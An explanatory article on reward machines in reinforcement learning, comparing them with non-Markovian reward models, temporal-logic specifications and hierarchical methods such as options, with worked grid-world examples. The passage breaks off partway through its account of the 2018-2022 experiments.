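# How Rodrigo Toro Icarte's papers compare reward machines with other ways of specifying history-dependent rewards

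## What a reward machine is and which rewards it can express

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that specifies the rewards of a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The machine takes in high-level events from the agent's surroundings, such as "the agent has reached the coffee machine", and its current state determines which reward function applies at each step. Rodrigo Toro Icarte, Toryn Klassen, Richard Valenzano and Sheila McIlraith introduced the idea in 2018.

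In *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues observed that a programmer writes the reward function, but the learning algorithm treats it as a black box that returns a number for each step. They proposed showing the agent the function's structure so that it could learn faster. They also claimed that reward machines can reward behaviour in ways that earlier task languages cannot express. These two claims need separate tests, because a formalism from 1996 can express every conceivable reward but gives a learner no structure it can use to learn faster.

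### Rewards that depend on history

Reinforcement learning usually models the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), a reward function r(s, a, s′) and a discount factor γ that sets how much later rewards count. When the agent takes action a in state s, it moves to state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a) and receives reward r(s, a, s′). "Markov" means that these probabilities and rewards don't depend on how the agent reached s. The agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards.

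Toro Icarte and his co-authors illustrate the problem with this model using a small grid that represents an office building. The agent moves one cell at a time in the four compass directions. Some cells hold a coffee machine, one cell is the office, and others hold decorations that break if the agent steps on them. The task is to bring coffee to the office without breaking anything. The reward for entering the office should be 1 if the agent has coffee and 0 if it does not. But if the state is only the agent's cell, the cell, the action and the next cell are the same in both cases. r(s, a, s′) must then return the same number for both, so no Markovian reward function over cells can describe the task.

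Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), in *Rewarding Behaviors*, studied this problem in planning, where the program knows the environment's probabilities in advance. Their work led to the non-Markovian reward decision process (NMRDP), an MDP whose reward function takes the whole history as its input. In *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2006) credit the 1996 paper with the model and define the reward on sequences of states. Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, in *LTL and Beyond*, adapt it to sequences of states and actions, so that R maps a history (s₀, a₀) … (sₙ, aₙ) sₙ₊₁ to a real number. Because the reward depends on the history, the best action may too.

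An NMRDP can express any dependence on the past, because R can be any function of the history, but the model leaves open how to write R down. Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2018) point out in *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards* that a designer can list a Markovian reward in a table but not a non-Markovian one, since the number of possible histories is infinite. Looking back on their earlier paper in *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1997) separate the problem of specifying how reward depends on history from that of solving the resulting process. They specified the dependence by attaching values to formulas of a temporal logic about the past. To solve the process, they gave an algorithm that adds to each state just enough history to determine the reward, which yields an ordinary MDP. In an example from Thiébaux and colleagues,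 rewarding only the first achievement of a goal requires adding just one bit, which records whether the goal has already been true.

### The parts of a reward machine

A reward machine is another way to write R down. The cleanest definition comes from Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, whose journal version appeared in 2022. It presupposes a finite set P of event symbols. In the office these are coffee, mail, office, decoration and four marked locations. A labelling function L takes each step (s, a, s′) and returns the set of events that are true after it. The machine itself has five parts:

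- U, a finite set of machine states;
- u₀, the start state, which belongs to U;
- F, a finite set of terminal states outside U, where the task ends (F is empty for a task that never ends);
- δᵤ, the state-transition function, which takes a machine state and a set of true events and returns the next machine state;
- δᵣ, the state-reward function, which assigns to every state in U a whole reward function over steps (s, a, s′).

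When the machine is in state u and the agent makes the step (s, a, s′), the agent receives δᵣ(u)(s, a, s′) and the machine moves to δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)).

A simple reward machine has a function δᵣ that takes a machine state and a set of events and returns a fixed number. Every simple machine is a special case of the full one, because the reward function that the full machine assigns to state u can return the same number based on the step's labels. The full version is useful when a reward depends on details that the events don't include. In one of the journal paper's experiments, a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah loses reward in proportion to the squared forces on its joints. That penalty varies continuously, so a simple machine, which has a finite list of numbers, cannot output it.

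The 2018 definition differs in small ways. It attaches reward functions to the transitions between machine states, has no terminal states, and lets the labels depend only on the environment state the agent has just reached. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that moving the reward functions from transitions to states does not reduce the range of rewards a machine can express.

For the coffee task a simple machine with two ordinary states is enough. In u₀ the agent has no coffee yet, and in u₁ it has some. From u₀, coffee leads to u₁ and pays 0. From u₁, the office leads to a terminal state and pays 1. A decoration leads from either state to a terminal state and pays 0. Any other set of events leaves the machine where it is, also for 0. Suppose the agent wanders into the office first, then finds the coffee and comes back:

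| Step | Events after the step | Machine state before | Machine state after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | u₀ | u₀ | 0 |
| 2 | office | u₀ | u₀ | 0 |
| 3 | none | u₀ | u₀ | 0 |
| 4 | coffee | u₀ | u₁ | 0 |
| 5 | none | u₁ | u₁ | 0 |
| 6 | office | u₁ | terminal | 1 |

Steps 2 and 6 can be the same move through the same door, but they earn different rewards because the reward machine is in a different state. If the agent had stepped on a decoration at step 5, the episode would have ended there with no reward.

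The reward becomes Markovian when the state includes the machine state. In the cross-product, each state is a pair ⟨s, u⟩ of an environment state and a machine state. The probability of moving from ⟨s, u⟩ to ⟨s′, u′⟩ under action a is p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise. The reward for the move is δᵣ(u)(s, a, s′). This is an ordinary MDP, and Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that any policy earns the same expected discounted return in it as in the original task. Standard algorithms therefore apply, with their usual guarantees. However, the state space is larger: an office of 100 cells becomes 200 pairs, not counting terminal ones.

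The agent has to observe the machine state for this to work. Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025) tested this in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, using a relative of the reward machine. Their agent had to visit the letters A, B, C and D on a grid in order, and failed if it visited any letter out of turn. Agents that observed the machine's state learned the task within 1,000 episodes, with or without extra rewards for intermediate progress. An earlier system that computed its rewards from the same specification but hid the state did not learn reliably, because the same move onto C sometimes led to success and sometimes to a penalty, and nothing its agent could observe explained the difference.

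The 1996 algorithm already added history to the state. The new idea in 2018 was to give the learner a reward machine, a small object separate from the environment. A learning algorithm can use it to look up the reward that any step would have produced in any machine state. The learning methods QRM and CRM depend on that lookup.

### Three properties and their limits

Toro Icarte and colleagues state three properties that determine what a reward machine can express. The first is that a reward machine can express any Markovian reward with a single state u₀, by setting δᵣ(u₀) to that reward function and never leaving u₀.

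The second concerns regular expressions, which are patterns built from single symbols by sequence, choice and repetition. A reward machine can express a history-dependent reward if the history matters only through which of finitely many regular expressions it matches. This follows from a classical result of automata theory, that every regular expression has a deterministic finite automaton (DFA), a finite-state machine that accepts exactly the matching sequences. Finitely many DFAs can be combined into one larger finite machine, whose state determines which expressions the history matches and therefore which reward applies. This class includes loops, conditions, subtasks in any order and safety constraints such as "break no decorations".

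According to the third property, a reward machine cannot express a reward that distinguishes histories in any other way. The paper's example is a reward that depends on how many times the agent has reached a state. This example applies only when the count has no fixed limit, because a reward machine can easily count up to a fixed limit. Rewarding the agent for its third coffee, for instance, takes three ordinary states, for zero, one and two coffees so far, plus a terminal state that the machine enters on the third.

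No finite reward machine, however many states it has, can express "give a reward when the number of coffees fetched equals the number of letters delivered". Suppose a machine with m states could. If the agent fetches coffee m + 1 times, there are more fetches than states, so the machine must be in the same state after two different numbers of fetches, i and j. If the agent then delivers i letters by the same route in both cases, the machine either rewards the last letter in both or in neither. It should reward that letter only when the agent fetched i coffees, so the machine is wrong in one of the two cases.

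That proof only works if episodes can be arbitrarily long. If no episode lasts more than H steps, the difference between coffees and letters stays between −H and H, and a machine with 2H + 1 states can track it exactly. More generally, any reward over bounded episodes in a finite environment depends on finitely many histories, and a finite set of sequences is always regular. Most reinforcement learning experiments cap episode length, so in them the third property affects how compactly a designer can write the reward and how many copies of each environment state the learner must handle. With H = 1,000, for example, the letters-and-coffee machine can still be built, but its 2,001 states make it undesirably large.

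Which rewards a reward machine can express also depends on the labels. The 2018 paper states the second and third properties for regular expressions over the event vocabulary P, while the journal paper states them for regular expressions over environment steps (s, a, s′). Suppose a building has two coffee machines but only one event, "coffee", and the reward at the office should be 2 for coffee from the left machine and 1 for coffee from the right. No reward machine over that vocabulary can express this, since both pickups produce the same event and leave the reward machine in the same state. Adding an event "left coffee" and one more state makes the reward expressible. The journal version in effect lets the designer choose labels as fine as the environment itself. It also corrects the third property, which is too strong in the 2018 wording. A reward machine's outputs are functions of the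 full step, so it can subtract a little reward on an unlabelled cell while it tracks the coffee, even though no expression over P mentions that cell.

Simple machines do not have this option. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, note that simple machines cannot express even some Markovian rewards without a suitable label. To reward reaching a particular state, the machine needs an event that marks that state. The first property therefore holds for the full definition but not for the simple one, which most published examples use.

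Reward machines are therefore less expressive than NMRDPs. Camacho and colleagues show that every reward machine, together with its labelling function, induces a reward on histories and so fits into an NMRDP, but the letters-and-coffee task shows that not every NMRDP reward can be written as a reward machine. The claim that reward machines are more expressive can only hold against other ways of writing the reward down, such as lists of subgoals or the temporal logics that Camacho and colleagues translate into reward machines. The advantage of a reward machine over an NMRDP is that it is finite, so a designer can draw it and a learner can use it.

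### Later machines

Both the 2018 paper and the journal paper leave anything beyond regular languages to future work and say it would require an external memory. The journal paper ends by suggesting a move up the Chomsky hierarchy, the standard ranking of formal languages by the kind of memory a machine needs to recognise them, and several groups have since done this.

*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds counters that the machine can raise, lower and test for zero. In one example, the agent must see the letter A N times, then B, then C exactly N times, where N changes from episode to episode. Two ordinary states and one counter suffice for every N. With two counters, such a machine can simulate any computer program. Bester and colleagues also prove that a counting automaton can emulate any reward machine without using more states than that machine. For learning,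 though, they cap the length of an episode, which also limits the counters. Under that cap, a plain reward machine could express the same task with one state per count. The counter therefore shortens the description, but the learner still has to handle every combination of cell, machine state and count.

*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack to the reward machine, a memory that gives access only to the item on top. Klassen and his co-author McIlraith were among the four researchers who introduced reward machines. In the paper's maze example, an agent earns a reward for finding a treasure and then retracing its path to the exit. The machine pushes each move onto the stack on the way in and removes it on the way out. One stack gives more expressive power than one counter and less than two. A policy that takes the entire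 stack as input is impractically large, since 20 moves in four directions allow over a trillion different stacks. In the maze, the top item alone determines the right move, so a policy that sees only that item is just as good. Varricchione and colleagues give a procedure for checking when a policy with such a limited view of the stack performs as well as one that sees all of it.

Donnelly and colleagues gave their machine memory by using the Runtime Monitoring Language, which engineers use to check running software and which can store values in variables. In one experiment, the letter A showed a number N from 1 to 10, and the agent then had to visit B, then C, then D N times. Their machine learned the task for every N. Counting automata with events for the numbers 1 to 3 failed on larger numbers, though the version with counterfactual updates learned faster on those three. The cut-off at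 3 was arbitrary, and a designer could add more events, so the result mostly shows how much work stored variables save the designer. Unlimited variables can also produce infinitely many machine states, which voids the usual convergence guarantee for tabular learning, but the experiments kept the number of states finite.

Other extensions keep the machine's memory finite. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2023), in *Omega-Regular Reward Machines*, combine reward machines with languages of infinite sequences. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, a longer version of a 2022 conference paper, let the machine output probability distributions over rewards. In their example, an agent sells gold or platinum at a market where prices fluctuate, but an ordinary reward machine can only output a fixed reward of 1 or 1.1. They also prove that two machines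 whose outputs have the same averages lead to the same optimal policy, so an agent that already has the machine could work with the averages. The distributions matter when the agent must infer the machine from noisy rewards, where older methods either find no machine that fits or produce an enormous one that fits the noise.

Krug and Neider remove the labelling function. The transitions of their symbolic reward machines carry formulas over the environment's own variables, for instance that a coordinate is below some threshold, so the machine works on the output of an unmodified environment. In their experiments, these machines matched the results of existing reward machine methods. A designer who writes one by hand still has to decide which distinctions matter and express them in the formulas. Krug and Neider's learning algorithm can do part of this work by inferring the machine from experience.

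## Comparison with temporal-logic rewards

Researchers used temporal logic to specify agents' rewards well before 2018. The designer writes a formula describing the desired behaviour, and the agent earns a reward when its history satisfies the formula. A common choice is linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes sequences using event symbols, the connectives "and", "or" and "not", and temporal operators such as "next", "until", "eventually" and "always".

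Camacho and colleagues illustrate LTL with a grid world based on the game Minecraft, where an agent gathers raw materials and makes things from them. In one task the agent has to build a bridge. It needs wood and iron, which it can gather in either order, and it must use the factory once it has both. With ◇ for "eventually" and ∧ for "and", the formula is:

◇(got_wood ∧ ◇used_factory) ∧ ◇(got_iron ∧ ◇used_factory)

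The left half requires the agent to get wood at some point and use the factory then or later. The right half requires the same for iron. One factory visit can satisfy both halves if it comes after both pickups, and an agent that visits the factory too early can return later. The smallest DFA for this task has five states: nothing collected, wood only, iron only, both, and done.

### Which logics match finite machines

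LTL formulas describe infinite sequences, while a DFA reads finite ones. Several related logics do have translations into DFAs:

- Co-safe LTL contains the LTL formulas that a finite sequence of events can satisfy for good, such as the bridge formula.
- LTL on finite traces (LTLf) keeps the syntax of LTL but evaluates formulas on finite sequences, so a formula can refer to the last step.
- Past LTL looks back from the current step, with "yesterday" and "since" in place of "next" and "until".
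- Linear dynamic logic on finite traces (LDLf) allows regular expressions inside its formulas.

Of these four logics, only LDLf can express everything that a DFA can. LTLf and past LTL are less expressive than LDLf and equal to each other. Co-safe LTL is weaker still, because it cannot describe anything that later events can undo, such as "the agent is in the office now".

The standard example of the gap is "the agent has fetched coffee an even number of times". A DFA needs two states for this, one for even and one for odd, but no LTLf formula can express it. For any LTLf formula, once an unbroken run of coffees is long enough, one more coffee doesn't change whether the formula is true, but every coffee changes whether the count is even.

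The same limit applies to a task from the 2018 paper by Toro Icarte and colleagues. The agent patrols four marked locations, and a four-state machine gives a reward of 1 each time the agent completes the lap A, B, C, D, ignoring visits that are out of turn. If the agent keeps walking the loop A, C, B, D instead, the machine advances at A and B in the first round, then at C and D in the second, where it gives the reward. It therefore rewards the agent at the end of every even-numbered round, and no finite set of LTLf or past LTL formulas can reproduce this pattern. Past LTL could express a stricter patrol that rewards the agent only when the last four marked locations it visited were A, B, C and D, in that order.

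### Translating formulas into reward machines

No single language suits every task, but writing a separate learning algorithm for each would take a lot of work. Camacho and colleagues therefore proposed reward machines as a common form. A designer writes the reward in any convenient language, software translates it into a reward machine, and any learning method for reward machines can then use it. Besides the logics above, the source languages they list include regular expressions and subsets of the programming language Golog and the specification language TLA+. McIlraith's lecture slides, *Formal Languages and Automata for Reward Function Specification and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021), show this process in a diagram that goes from the languages through DFAs to reward machines and then to the learning methods.

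The translation starts from a set of pairs (r₁ : φ₁), …, (rₙ : φₙ), each of which attaches a number to a formula. After every step, the agent receives the sum of the numbers whose formulas its history so far satisfies:

R(τ) = r₁·1(τ satisfies φ₁) + … + rₙ·1(τ satisfies φₙ)

Here τ is the history, and 1(…) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This rule can give the same reward repeatedly. For example, "eventually get coffee and then reach the office" stays true once it has become true, so the agent would be rewarded again at every later step. Camacho and colleagues prevent this in their LTLf formula for coffee delivery by adding a clause that allows the agent, once it has had coffee, to be in the office only at the final step. Their past LTL version instead requires that the agent had not yet had coffee on any earlier visit to the office.

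The construction converts each formula φₖ into a DFA and runs the DFAs in parallel as one reward machine. Each state of this machine is a list with one state from each DFA. When events arrive, every DFA moves, and the machine outputs the sum of rₖ over the DFAs that have just entered an accepting state.

Suppose the office task pays 10 when the agent delivers coffee for the first time, provided it has never stepped on a decoration, and 3 when it first collects the mail. The coffee DFA has four states: no coffee, has coffee, just delivered, and over. The mail DFA has three: no mail, just collected, and over. A short run looks like this:

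| Events after the step | Coffee DFA | Mail DFA | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | has coffee | no mail | 0 |
| mail | has coffee | just collected | 3 |
| office | just delivered | over | 10 |
| office | over | over | 0 |

Camacho and colleagues prove that the constructed machine and the weighted formulas give the same reward after every history. They also prove that if the DFAs have m₁, …, mₙ states, the machine needs at most m₁ × … × mₙ states and 2ⁿ reward functions, one for each set of formulas that could be true together. In the example, this allows up to 4 × 3 = 12 states and four reward functions, which return 0, 3, 10 and 13.

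The bound is often loose. The agent cannot be in the office and the mail room at once, so the machine never outputs 13. Because a reward machine can give reward during a transition, it also does not need separate states for "just delivered" and "over", or for "just collected" and "over". Merging each pair leaves 3 × 2 = 6 states.

Translating a formula into a DFA can take far more computation than combining the DFAs. For co-safe LTL, LTLf and LDLf, the number of DFA states can grow double-exponentially with the length of the formula. For scale, 2^(2ⁿ) is 65,536 at n = 4 and over four billion at n = 5. Double-exponential growth is the worst case, and Camacho and colleagues report that existing translation tools work well in practice. They give the same bound for past LTL, but a single exponential is enough there, because whether a past formula is true depends only on the current events and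 on which of its parts were true one step earlier. A DFA can store one bit for each part, so n parts require at most about 2ⁿ states.

*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) still uses reward machines as the common form for instructing agents, partly because they cover LTLf and regular expressions. Its agent learns the labelling function from example trajectories that come with the correct events. The agent can then attempt any reward machine over those events and compute its own rewards. Learning the labelling function means that nobody has to supply event detectors by hand. Translating a formula into a reward machine doesn't remove that work, because both depend on the detectors.

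### Rewards "to varying degrees"

Toro Icarte and colleagues argued in 2018 that reward machines can reward behaviours "to varying degrees", whereas methods based on LTL only reward the agent for completing a task. The journal version repeats the claim that earlier approaches cannot express such rewards.

The claim holds when reward machines are compared with methods that reward the agent for satisfying a single formula. A formula is either true or false of a history, so one formula with one reward value cannot give 10 for coffee, 3 for mail and 0 for everything else.

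This argument is much weaker against the work on NMRDPs. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove attached values to several formulas in 1996, and Camacho and colleagues, like them, sum the values of the formulas that are true. The 2018 paper does not cite the 1996 work. The journal version lists the 2019 paper by Camacho and colleagues among the earlier approaches, although that paper's weighted formulas can give behaviours as many levels of reward as the designer likes.

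The two theorems of 2019 only lead from formulas to machines. The paper does not prove the converse, but a short argument shows that every simple reward machine is equivalent to a set of weighted regular expressions:

1. Take a number c that the machine can output. Turn the machine into a DFA by adding one bit to its state, which records whether the latest output was c. Terminal states become ordinary states that output 0 for ever.
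2. Let the DFA accept whenever that bit is 1. It then accepts exactly the histories whose last step earned c.
3. Every DFA has an equivalent regular expression, so some expression e_c matches exactly those histories.
4. Repeat this for every nonzero output and collect the pairs (c : e_c). Each step has only one output, so at most one expression matches any history, and its number is the reward that the machine gives.

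Simple reward machines and weighted regular expressions can therefore express exactly the same rewards. The patrol machine, for example, becomes a single pair with the number 1 and the expression

([¬A]\* A [¬B]\* B [¬C]\* C [¬D]\* D)⁺

where [¬A]\* stands for any number of steps without A, and ⁺ means "one or more times". The two forms can differ greatly in length, because in the worst case the regular expression is exponentially longer than the machine.

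Weighted LDLf formulas, which Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi used for NMRDPs in 2018, have the same expressive power as simple reward machines. Simple reward machines can express tasks that the weighted past LTL of 1996 cannot, such as the patrol task, which needs a kind of counting that past LTL lacks. The number of reward levels doesn't explain this difference, since the patrol task gives only one reward amount.

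The states of a full reward machine can output whole reward functions, so it can express rewards that no finite list of weighted formulas can produce, such as Half-Cheetah's penalty for using force. But this penalty applies in the same way in every machine state, so adding one ordinary Markovian reward to the weighted formulas would cover it. A penalty that changes with the machine state would require formulas that carry reward functions instead of numbers. Weighted regular expressions that carry reward functions also match the full machine, using one expression for each machine state.

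### Goals over infinite sequences

LTL has a clear advantage for tasks where no finite history can show whether the agent has succeeded, such as "visit A infinitely often" (□◇A, where □ means "always"). However often the agent has visited A, it may never visit A again.

In the Oxford doctoral thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, Shao (2025) chooses LTL partly for this reason. Shao also considers LTL more concise and intuitive than reward machines, because a formula describes what should happen, while a reward machine describes how to assign rewards.

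LTL formulas are shorter than reward machines for some tasks. "Collect ten items in any order" takes ten short clauses joined by "and", but a reward machine needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states to record which items the agent already has. The shorter formula helps the designer more than the learner, which still has to handle all 1,024 states if it works with the translated machine. For other tasks the machine is simpler. A terminal state is enough to prevent a second reward for coffee, while the LTLf formula needs an extra clause.

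A reward machine can track whether a count is even, which LTL cannot do, so Shao goes too far in calling reward machines strictly weaker than LTL. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of specifying an agent's objective by the policy rankings each can produce. They scored an LTL formula by the probability that the agent satisfies it, and a reward machine by its expected discounted reward. They found that each can express a task that the other cannot.

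The patrol machine has no terminal state, so it can run forever, but discounting can make the optimal policy fail an infinite goal. Suppose a lap takes 10 steps by lift and 20 by the stairs, and the lift breaks down just after the third lap, trapping the agent inside. The machine gives a reward of 1 per lap, and γ = 0.9. Three laps by lift earn 0.9⁹ + 0.9¹⁹ + 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.570. The best policy that patrols forever takes the lift twice and then always the stairs, which earns about 0.541. The agent that maximizes discounted reward therefore gets trapped and satisfies "complete laps infinitely often" with probability 0. Raising γ to 0.99 reverses the ranking, but for any fixed γ below 1, a long enough staircase makes getting trapped optimal again.

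The LTL goal has the opposite weakness. A lap every 10 steps and a lap every million steps both satisfy it, since both continue forever. A designer who wants frequent patrols needs a reward that depends on speed, such as the one the patrol machine provides.

Replacing the discounted sum with the long-run average reward per step solves part of the problem, since a trapped agent then averages 0. But a machine that gives a reward of 1 for every visit to A can still favor the wrong policy. Suppose a safe loop passes A once every 1,000 steps, while a door leads with probability ½ to a room where the agent is at A on every step, and otherwise to a room without A. Taking the door has the higher average reward, 0.5 against 0.001, but it satisfies the LTL goal only half the time, while the loop always satisfies it. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves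 that, for "visit A infinitely often", every machine that reads only event labels has some environment in which a policy with the best average reward fails to maximize the probability of satisfying the goal.

A machine that reads the full step (s, a, s′) can avoid this. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) shows how to translate every LTL goal into such a machine, using average rewards, while preserving optimal policies. The designer must know the environment's states and actions but not its transition probabilities. The machine can detect when the agent has settled into a set of states that guarantees the goal, and give a reward of 1 per step from then on, however rarely A occurs. In the example, the average reward is 1 for the safe loop and ½ for the gamble, as the LTL goal requires.

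The same paper shows why the machine's memory matters, with the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. After its one visit, the car drives around elsewhere forever. A car that never visits the station can do the same driving, so any Markovian reward function gives both cars the same long-run average reward. A reward machine with three states, for no visits, one visit and more than one, can give a reward of 1 per step only in the one-visit state.

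These translations limit what can be guaranteed about learning. No algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy after a bounded amount of experience for LTL goals in general, or for average rewards, so the 2024 paper proves only that learning succeeds in the limit. Discounted rewards allow such guarantees. One compromise is to discount the logic, so that a formula is worth more the sooner its events happen. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) shows that if all operators in a formula share one discount factor, there is a reward machine whose discounted return equals the formula's value on every infinite sequence.

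### Rewards that miss the designer's intention

A designer can specify the wrong reward with either a formula or a machine. In the journal paper, Toro Icarte and colleagues concede that reward machines do not solve this problem in general, although they may help a designer describe behaviour that extends over time. The agent may find an unintended way to earn the reward, or the optimal policy may, as a side effect, harm the environment in a way the designer forgot to penalize. For example, the reward machine for the coffee task protects the decorations only because the designer included them among the events. If the shortest route to the office also crosses a freshly mopped floor, and there is no event for that, the agent will leave footprints on every delivery.

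## Comparison with options and other hierarchical methods

Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits a task into subtasks that are easier to learn and that the agent can reuse. It gave learners task structure long before reward machines did. Toro Icarte and his co-authors compare their work with four of its methods:

- Options, which Sutton, Precup and Singh described in 1999, are reusable sub-policies. Each option is a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩, where I is the set of states in which it may start, π is the policy the agent follows while it runs, and β gives the probability that it stops in each state. A higher-level policy picks the next option.
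- Hierarchies of abstract machines (HAMs), from Parr and Russell (1998), are partial programs that a designer writes as finite-state machines. In some machine states the program fixes what the agent does, and in others the agent learns what to choose.
- MAXQ, from Dietterich (2000), arranges subtasks in a tree. It splits the value of starting a subtask into the reward earned during it and the reward expected afterwards for finishing the parent task.
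- Policy sketches, from Andreas, Klein and Levine (2017), describe each task as a sequence of named steps, such as "get wood, use workbench". The agent learns one policy per name and reuses it in every task that contains the name.

### How a hierarchy can rule out the best policy

In the 2018 reward machine paper, Toro Icarte and colleagues argue that hierarchical methods such as options can exclude the best policy, because the hierarchy limits what the agent can do and the designer chooses it separately from the reward. A reward machine defines the reward itself, so an algorithm can split the task by machine state without excluding any policy.

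Suppose an agent must bring coffee to the office for a reward of 1, with γ = 0.9. One coffee machine is 3 steps from the agent and 9 steps from the office. Another is 5 steps from the agent and 3 steps from the office. The designer provides two options, "get coffee" and "go to the office", and trains each to reach its own goal in as few steps as possible.

| Coffee machine | Total steps | Value to the "get coffee" option | Return for the whole task |
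|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 3 + 9 = 12 | 0.9² = 0.81 | 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.314 |
| Far | 5 + 3 = 8 | 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656 | 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.478 |

The "get coffee" option learns to go to the near machine. The higher-level policy can only decide when to run that option, so the agent loses about a third of the possible return however long it trains. Policy sketches have a related problem, because they use a single "get coffee" policy for every task, wherever the agent has to go next.

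A designer can avoid the loss by providing a separate option for each coffee machine. Adding the one-step actions to the options also works, since the agent can then follow any policy, but this removes some of the simplification that options were meant to provide. The 2018 paper therefore goes too far in claiming that none of these approaches can guarantee an optimal policy. The claim is true of hierarchies that restrict the agent, such as the two options above.

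### Updating every machine state at once

The learning rule for reward machines comes from LPOPL (LTL Progression for Off-Policy Learning), an algorithm for temporal-logic tasks that Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues introduced in *Teaching Multiple Tasks to an RL Agent using LTL* (2018). Progression rewrites a formula after each step so that only the unfinished part remains. For example, once b has happened, "eventually b, and then eventually c" becomes "eventually c".

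Before training, LPOPL collects every formula that its tasks can turn into and sets up a value function for each. The tasks "b, then c" and "d, then c" need three value functions, because both can turn into "eventually c". A value function Q_ψ(s, a) estimates the discounted reward for taking action a in state s and then acting optimally for formula ψ. After each real step from s to s′, LPOPL updates all of them:

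Q_ψ(s, a) ← Q_ψ(s, a) + α [r + γ max_a′ Q_ψ′(s′, a′) − Q_ψ(s, a)]

Here α is the learning rate and ψ′ is what remains of ψ after the step. The reward r is 1 if the step completes ψ and 0 otherwise. If the step completes ψ or makes ψ impossible to complete, the term for future reward is zero.

Q-learning for reward machines (QRM) replaces the formulas with machine states. It keeps one value function q_u for each state u and updates all of them after every step:

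q_u(s, a) ← q_u(s, a) + α [δᵣ(u)(s, a, s′) + γ max_a′ q_u′(s′, a′) − q_u(s, a)], where u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′))

Suppose the agent has no coffee and walks from the corridor into the office. Let α = 0.5 and let all estimates start at 0. The machine is really in u₀ (no coffee), but QRM makes two updates:

- For u₀, the step earns 0 and the machine stays in u₀. The new estimate is 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 0.
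- For u₁ (has coffee), the same step would have earned 1 and ended the task. The new estimate is 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5.

Ordinary Q-learning makes only the first update, so it learns nothing from this visit about delivering coffee. QRM has an estimate of the value of entering the office with coffee before the agent has found any.

The term q_u′ also prevents the mistake with the near coffee machine. When the agent picks up coffee, the update for u₀ uses the values of u₁ at that location. After enough training, having coffee at the near machine is worth 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.430, and having it at the far one is worth 0.9² = 0.81. Discounted back to the start, these values are 0.314 and 0.478, so the agent learns to go to the far machine.

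When there are several tasks, QRM updates the value function for every machine state of every task. In the 2018 paper's example, three tasks have machines with 4, 4 and 5 states, which makes 13 value functions. An agent that enters the office while learning to patrol also gets better at the two delivery tasks.

In the journal paper, Toro Icarte and colleagues present a simpler version of QRM called counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM), which learns one value function that takes the machine state as an input. After each real step, CRM generates one experience for every machine state and passes them all to an off-policy learning algorithm. When values are stored in tables, QRM and CRM make identical updates. With neural networks, QRM needs a separate network for each machine state, while CRM needs one larger network. The two performed about equally well in the experiment that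 compared them.

Both methods converge to an optimal policy in the tabular case, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The proof uses the fact that the machine state does not affect how the environment changes. A step from s to s′ is equally likely whether or not the agent has coffee, so the generated experiences follow the same probabilities as real ones. The guarantee does not apply when neural networks replace the tables.

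### Options taken from the machine

The journal paper also describes a hierarchical method, HRM, which automatically extracts options from a reward machine. Each option is trained to move the machine from one state to a particular next state, and it stops when the machine state changes. The reward for training it is the usual reward, plus a bonus if the machine moves to the intended state and an optional penalty if it moves to a different one. A higher-level policy chooses among the options available in the current machine state. For example, when the agent has to deliver both coffee and mail, that policy can learn to fetch whichever is closer first.

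HRM trains all its options at once from the same experience, so it often learns quickly. But the bonus rewards each option for finishing as soon as possible, regardless of what comes next, so an HRM agent also goes to the nearer coffee machine.

A third technique, reward shaping, adds small rewards that encourage progress through the machine without changing which policies are optimal. It computes these rewards by treating the machine as a small planning problem.

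### Experiments from 2018 to 2022

The experiments used small grids and simple simulations, and the option-based rivals were ones that the researchers built themselves. They did not run MAXQ.

Toro Icarte and colleagues tested LPOPL on Minecraft-like grids, using the ten tasks that Andreas, Klein and Levine had written for policy sketches. They generated five maps at random and selected five "adversarial" maps from 1,000, the ones where solving each subtask separately most harmed the overall solution. They compared LPOPL with a deep Q-network (DQN) on the cross-product and two option-based learners, one of which ignored options that could not advance the task.

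LPOPL reached the optimal solution on all ten tasks. The option-based learner that ignored useless options converged to worse solutions, and the difference was clearest on the adversarial maps. Although LPOPL had to learn 27 value functions and the option-based learner had to learn 8 option policies, the two at first improved at a similar rate.

The researchers also tried policy sketches, which failed to solve even the simplest task. They suspected that the learning algorithm could not handle repeated episodes on the same map, since Andreas and colleagues had used a new random map for each episode. This result is therefore weak evidence against policy sketches.

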